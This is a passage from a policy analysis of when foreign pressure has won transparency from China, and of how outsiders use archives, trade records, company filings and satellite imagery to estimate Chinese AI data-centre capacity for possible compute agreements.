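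Beijing gave up very little by walking away. It argues that the United States and Russia, which each have several thousand warheads, should reduce their arsenals before asking China to limit its own, which has about 600. Keeping the locations of warheads and missiles secret also helps a smaller force survive an attack, so China has more to lose from inspection than the two larger powers. In this case China applied the pressure, punishing Washington over a separate issue by withholding something Washington wanted.

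The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, so Beijing can now reply that the two largest nuclear powers do not accept inspections either. Trump said in October that he was talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation, according to a headline printed alongside The Standard's *China's securities regulator vows to prioritise market stability as global risks mount* (2026). His remark does not amount to resumed consultations, let alone inspections.

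### The refusal over Covid

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid. The next month Beijing put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, and later restricted wine and other goods. It gave trade reasons for the duties, but few in Canberra believed them. At the WHO's annual assembly that May, China supported a milder resolution calling for a study of where the virus came from.

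A team of foreign scientists arrived in Wuhan in January 2021 and stayed for four weeks, including two in quarantine. They worked with Chinese scientists, who had already done most of the research. The visitors asked for anonymised records of each of the 174 patients known from December 2019 but received summaries. Their report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded that the idea needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data.

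In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second study that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Within a week Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, rejected the plan and accused the WHO of arrogance towards science. The WHO had no power to compel China to accept the audits. In early 2023 Chinese researchers posted genetic data from a Wuhan market to an international database, but the data became unavailable after foreign scientists found and downloaded it. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not shared hundreds of early virus sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the laboratories' work and safety. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which makes a new American push through the organisation unlikely.

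### When pressure works

| Case | Cost of refusing | Sensitivity | Reciprocal? | Who inspects | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit papers | Trading bans on nearly 170 companies | Moderate | On paper | An American regulator | Since 2022 |
| Civilian nuclear sites | Reputation, some foreign supply | Low, since Beijing lists the sites | Other nuclear powers make similar offers | IAEA | Since 1989 |
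| Plutonium reports | Almost none | Low at first, then high | Yes, nine countries | Nobody | About 20 years, then stopped |
| Chemical plants | Trade limits, reputation | Mostly trade secrets | Yes | OPCW | Since 1997 |
| Nuclear arms talks | Almost none | High | In principle | Nobody | One round, then suspended |
| Covid origins | Criticism | Very high | No | WHO team, jointly with China | One visit |

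The audit case is the strongest evidence that pressure works. American regulators had sought the same access for a decade without success. Within months of the first formal finding, when two more would have triggered a trading ban, Chinese officials were handing over documents. China's economy was weak in 2022 and its companies needed foreign money, so the law may have had more effect than it would have in a better year, but the change is still hard to explain without the law.

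The law's design also helped. Congress named one thing Beijing had to do, set a deadline, and left the decision to a technical body that would lift the threat once inspectors got in. The same rule applied to every country. Chinese officials could comply without admitting any wrongdoing, and the most likely embarrassment was a bad report on an accounting firm.

Foreign governments offered Beijing nothing like this over Covid. Releasing the patients' records would not have ended the demands, and it might have helped people who wanted to make China pay for the pandemic. The American state of Missouri sued China in 2020, and a judge awarded it $24 billion in 2025. Refusing to release the records brought mostly criticism. Foreign pressure did not create the secrecy, since Chinese officials had already withheld the records when President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to look again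 at the virus's origins. But pressure may have hardened China's position and made a reopening harder, as Beijing rejected the laboratory audits about two months after Biden's order.

Two American visits in 2026 suggest that who is visiting also matters. In July the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a congressional advisory body that had earlier complained about China's vague security laws, sent a delegation to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. Its press release, *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), describes the visit as a fact-finding trip. According to Wang Su's *The Uninvited Inspectors* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, leading technology companies would not meet the delegation. The article adds that the commission had urged Washington in 2025 to tighten export controls.

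Weeks later Steve Daines, a senator close to Trump, toured several technology companies in Hangzhou and rode in an autonomous aircraft in Guangzhou, according to the Russian news agency Prime, citing the South China Morning Post. The companies were different, and his visit was a courtesy tour, not an inspection. Still, Chinese companies had little reason to help people whose findings might be used to restrict them.

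Pressure seems to work when the penalty would hurt Beijing more than disclosure would, and when complying removes the penalty. Transparency threatened China's security only mildly for audit files and chemical plants, but severely for warheads and, as China's programme grew, for plutonium. No foreign government has yet threatened a penalty large enough to change Beijing's mind about warheads or plutonium. Beijing sometimes restores access without any foreign threat, as it did when it resumed publishing youth unemployment figures.

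### Which case AI compute resembles

Commercial data centres are most like chemical plants. Most of their work is civilian, private companies own many of them, and the same equipment could serve a weapons programme. The United States has at least as many as China, so both countries would be opening their own industry to inspection. An AI agreement could borrow the main parts of the chemical weapons treaty, including declarations, visits at short notice, protection for trade secrets and inspectors from an international body.

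Chemical weapons inspections are a poor model for AI inspections because the evidence and the military value differ. A chemist can test samples from a tank for traces of a banned substance. Chips keep no such trace of last month's work, so inspectors would need recording equipment in place beforehand. Most governments that signed the chemical weapons treaty also thought they could manage without those weapons, while few people in Washington or Beijing think they could manage without AI.

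The audit case is a better guide to getting Beijing to agree. Washington could sell China more advanced chips on condition that inspectors may check where they are and how companies use them. In the audit case, Congress could threaten Chinese companies with the loss of a stock market they were already using. Washington has already cut off most of the chips, so it would have to offer to restore some access. That offer will be worth less each year if Huawei's chips improve. Beijing could also accept inspections at data centres with American chips and move sensitive work to others with Chinese ones, much as the five state-owned companies left New York.

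An AI agreement would also require much more of the Americans. The audit agreement is reciprocal on paper, but under an AI agreement American companies would have to let inspectors acting for China into the buildings where they train their best models.

Military data centres are more like warheads, and Beijing will probably refuse to let inspectors into them whatever it is offered. An agreement that begins with voluntary declarations of large training runs could fail the same way China's plutonium reports did. Beijing published its plutonium figure while it revealed little, then stopped without penalty when the figure began to matter. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September has the same weakness, since neither has named a penalty for failing to use it.

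## What can be recovered without China's consent

Foreigners can keep copies of what China once published, read other countries' records of their trade with China, and photograph the country from space, all without Beijing's consent. These methods recover a good deal about things that are large, traded abroad or once public, but very little about what officials plan or why.

### Saved copies

The cheapest substitute for a source that has been taken offline is a copy saved beforehand. Brussee advises scholars to save their sources with online tools or to build new archives hosted outside China. One of the largest such archives is the court database behind Wu and Yang's portal. Its builders collected about 44 million judgments that courts had posted by mid-2018, and another 96 million posted by 2022. A judgment that a court deleted in 2021 may survive there, although some later records are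 incomplete.

Saved collections also have gaps. Brussee's collection had 6.7 per cent fewer documents from the education ministry than PKULaw and 2.4 per cent more from Guangdong province. Differences of that size hardly matter for studying trends, but they mean that a document missing from a collection may still have existed.

An archive cannot contain what nobody published, such as the latest five-year plan for science. It also cannot copy new pages from a website that shuts it out, as Anhui's geo-block shuts out the Wayback Machine. Other sites limit bulk copying. The foreign ministry's database of spokespeople's remarks, for example, returns only the last 1,000 results for any search.

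### Customs records and company filings

China's customs service does not release shipping records, but some of its trading partners release theirs. Hallahan, Rasmussen and Kwok (2025) explain in *China*, the Secretariat chapter on tracing assets, that American records name the sender and recipient and give the product, quantity, weight and value. In one insurance dispute, the trade data did not show the shipments described in the claimant's documents, so the documents were probably forged.

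Economists also compare exporters' figures with importers' figures for the same trade. In a 2004 study, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's figures for exports to China with China's figures for the same imports. They found that tax evasion rose by about 3 per cent for each percentage point increase in the Chinese tax rate. Evasion doesn't account for all of any such gap, because importers usually count freight and insurance, which may add 5 to 10 per cent, and goods that pass through Hong Kong can be recorded under the wrong country.

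For AI, trade statistics are most useful for tracking chip-making machines, which are expensive and come from a handful of countries. They are much less useful for tracking smuggled chips, because smugglers lie on customs forms. Public American shipping records cover only sea freight, and AI chips usually travel by air.

Companies that raise money outside mainland China have to disclose some of their costs. Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 reported about 2.2 billion yuan of research spending in 2024, most of it on computing. If 1.5 billion yuan of that, or about $210 million, went on renting chips at $2 an hour, it would pay for about 105 million chip-hours, or 12,000 chips running all year. The price is an assumption, and halving it would double the number of chips. Filings leave out the most secretive organisations, such as Huawei, which isn't listed on any exchange,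 and army laboratories, which don't publish accounts.

### Night lights, commercial data and translation

Satellites that measure light at night give economists a check on official growth figures. Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so real growth of 4 per cent would be reported as 5.4 per cent. But this is an average across many countries, and Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin had earlier used night lights to argue that China's growth was higher than the official figures. Night lights are an uncertain guide because nobody knows exactly how much light a given amount of output should produce. They also don't help find data centres, which are no brighter than many other industrial buildings.

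Electricity use is a better sign of industrial activity. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he watched electricity, rail freight and bank lending because he didn't trust the growth figures. However, the electricity totals come from the Chinese state, which could stop publishing them too.

Investors buy commercial substitutes for official series that have ended. *China's missing public data*, by Gao, describes datasets that stand in for figures on land sales, unemployment and foreign investment. Once an official series ends, nobody can check its replacement's new figures against it, so their error is unknown. Most of the suppliers Gao describes are in China, so Beijing could restrict their foreign sales, as happened with Wind.

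Commercial firms also collect data on AI projects. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), from the American intelligence company Strider, cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Strider found projects with more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity, about seven times the 105 exaflops it gives as Beijing's goal for 2025. The total includes plans, so it is better evidence of what developers hoped to build than of how many chips were running.

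Machine translation lets people who don't read Chinese use much of this material. If each of the 310,000 documents that Brussee collected had 1,500 words, a translator working through 2,500 words a day would need more than 700 years to finish. Software could do it in days, but with some errors. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system matched human translators on sentences from Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then found that evaluators preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences. Today's systems are much better, but some Chinese words remain ambiguous even for experts. *Anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so a rule on AI *anquan* may concern accidents, spies or both.

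### Finding and sizing data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find and measure AI data centres. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, the news or a social media post. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. In China, a building often covers the substation.

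Cooling equipment is the best guide to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat. In images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit and estimate how much heat it removes. They multiply that by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment. If 100 units each remove 1.8 megawatts (MW) and the allowance is 1.2, the estimate for the computers is 150 MW. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the real figure would probably be between 107 and 210 MW.

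Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. It noticed the mistake because the result was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Satellite images are also useful for testing companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images showed that they were only nearing completion around August. According to the study, satellite images work well for following construction but are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

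For three large sites in northern China, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei* give these estimates, all from 2026:

| Site | Power for computers | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Assumed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Hohhot | 170 MW | 81,000 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 |

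The power estimates are much more reliable than the compute estimates, because satellites can photograph cooling units but not chips. The compute estimates depend heavily on which chip is assumed, as Zhangbei shows. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* gives 85 MW and 66,000 H100 equivalents for the site, next to an image from December 2025. The table, which uses figures from the site's main page, lists twice as much power but half as much compute. Epoch AI probably changed its assumption about the chips, since the H20 is far slower than the H100.

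Zhangbei has barely enough chips for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the lower estimate, and twice as many as it needs on the higher one. Outsiders have located the building and measured its cooling, but they can't tell how far its computing capacity is from a threshold that an agreement might set.

Images can still help show whether a site is running. At Zhangbei, analysts saw snow in the fan openings of some cooling units. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off. At Ulanqab, they saw that one building had all its cooling units but an unfinished roof. Based on the pace of earlier construction, Epoch AI expected the building to open by the end of 2026.

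American permits often list a data centre's backup generators, which provides a second measure of its power, but Epoch AI does not list permits among its sources for the three Chinese estimates. The Chinese press can fill some of the gap. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centres and that electricity there costs 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The city calls itself "fertile land for tokens". A local government that wants investors has good reason to keep publishing such information, even if Beijing's secrecy officials disapprove.

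Epoch AI's public database of data centres has grown quickly. It started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had 99 sites a year later, according to *Data Centers*. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent.

China's share of the coverage is small. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the same data, counted three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributed the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. *Design Studio*, a student project that mapped data centres in Zhangjiakou, found that Google's maps had misaligned streets and blurred areas, and that some Chinese websites did not open from abroad.

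### The odds of finding a hidden site

Nobody appears to have published an overall probability of finding a hidden data centre. The closest recent work is by Koopmanschap and Barten, but their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection assumes that owners don't try to hide their sites. If they did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-class chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

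Electricity data would help, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring the grid requires the cooperation of the power companies, which in China belong mostly to the state. A steady load of 10 MW could be a data center, but it could also be a factory or a large hospital. According to Scher, 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, and some naval reactors can produce that much, so a determined state might power a site without using the grid.

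Outsiders could also look for the many people and companies that a data centre needs. Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' statements and documents, because a data centre contains many specialised parts besides chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions technicians who install heating and cooling systems as possible sources of information.

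Suppose that China builds an undeclared site with 20,000 chips, and that foreigners have five chances of learning about it: satellite images, electricity data, supplier and customs records, public tenders, and people who worked there. Suppose also that each has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the site, and that the five are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83 per cent.

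If secrecy cuts each chance to 10 per cent, the result is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent.

These percentages are invented, but they show how several weak sources can add up to a fairly strong one, and how quickly that strength disappears when they all get worse together.

Real sources are not independent. Analysts often look at a satellite image only because a news report told them where to look, so if censors remove the report, the image may go unexamined. A single order can also cut off access to tenders, company records and local news. Most importantly, a government that wants to hide a site will try to hide it from every source.

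Suppose that half of all undeclared sites are simply unannounced, and each source has a 50 per cent chance of revealing any given one. The government deliberately hides the other half, and each source has a 10 per cent chance of revealing any given one of those. The average is still 30 per cent per source, but the chance that at least one source reveals a site drops from 83 to 69 per cent. For the deliberately hidden sites, which would matter most to an agreement, it is only 41 per cent.

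False alarms are another problem. If five independent sources each wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary buildings, together they will flag about 5 per cent. Among 1,000 large industrial buildings, that is about 49 false leads. A foreign analyst would have to follow up each one, and without access to the site may never find out whether it is false.

These methods work even less well for research that uses few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. It suggests monitoring published AI research, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses scientific papers. This would probably catch researchers who publish work that breaks a rule, but not those who stop publishing.

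### A public translation centre

American lawmakers have twice proposed reviving the public translation of foreign material. Dawn's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armoury to counter China* describes a 2021 bill that would have spent $80 million a year through fiscal 2026 on a centre focused on China. The centre was modelled on the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media during the Cold War.

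In April 2024 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to set up a federally funded research centre for translation (U.S. Congress, *Open Translation Center Act*). Joaquin Castro's office (2024) said the centre would translate official speeches and documents from China, Russia and other countries, and train linguists and analysts. US intelligence agencies already translate such material, but according to *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research* (Tammy Baldwin's office), the public and policymakers cannot easily get the results.

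The 2024 bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no later version appears to have become law. Volunteers, universities and research institutes still translate important Chinese laws, but nobody is required to translate the thousands of dull documents where a policy change may first appear.

Machine translation has weakened part of the case for the centre, since scholars can now get a rough English version of almost any document for very little money. It would be more valuable today for the centre to save the originals, check important translations and train people to interpret the documents. Congress could add a permanent archive to the proposal, so that documents would remain available after Beijing deleted them. A centre that depends on annual funding could still close suddenly, as the cuts to Radio Free Asia showed.

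### When publishing closes a source

The main objection to open-source research is that Chinese officials can learn from a published finding which record to close. Restrictions reportedly followed CSET's study of military chip purchases, for example.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a source yields one useful finding a year. If nobody writes about it, officials have a 10 per cent chance of closing it in any year, and it lasts ten years on average. If researchers publish what they find, the chance rises to 40 per cent and the average falls to two and a half years. Keeping quiet therefore yields ten findings on average, compared with two and a half from publishing, so it is better only if a finding that few people see is worth more than a quarter of a public one.

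Researchers can partly avoid this choice by delaying publication until they have collected what they need. A year's delay does little harm to a study of long-term military purchasing but would make a warning about a training run useless.

Researchers can also share sensitive sources only with people they trust, much as Probasco and colleagues did with individual army tenders. Other experts can then check the work, but the original researchers decide who sees the evidence, and they may be slower to share it with their critics.

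The best precaution is to save the whole collection before publishing anything from it. Researchers then keep the past records even if officials close the source, though they lose future ones. Saving a copy takes little work compared with the research itself and should be routine.

Researchers have less reason to withhold findings based on sources Beijing cannot close, such as American customs records or a satellite company's photographs. Publishing such findings can still teach people how to hide. For example, Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, and a Chinese builder who reads that could copy the design to avoid detection.

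### The risk to people in China

Remote research reduces the danger to people in China but does not remove it. A foreign archivist who can't get past a geo-block may ask a student in Shanghai to download the files, and an analyst who can't identify a building may ask a local driver to photograph it. The Anti-Espionage Law is worded so broadly that no one can promise either of them that this is safe. Researchers should not ask anyone in China for something they can learn from a satellite image, even if the image costs several hundred dollars.

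Leaving out a source's name may not be enough to protect them. If only six engineers have seen a document, publishing it puts all six under suspicion. The draft treaty expects whistleblowers to come forward because governments would sign it only if people were widely worried about AI. That may happen in some countries, but being worried about AI would not protect a Chinese engineer from prosecution.

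Archives can also harm the people named in them, who never agreed to take part. Hallahan and colleagues report that courts have not removed names from judgments published before 2022. If they do, copies abroad will still identify workers who sued their employers and people who finished their sentences long ago. Archivists could reduce this harm by removing private names from the public version, and still preserve the court record by letting scholars apply to see the original.
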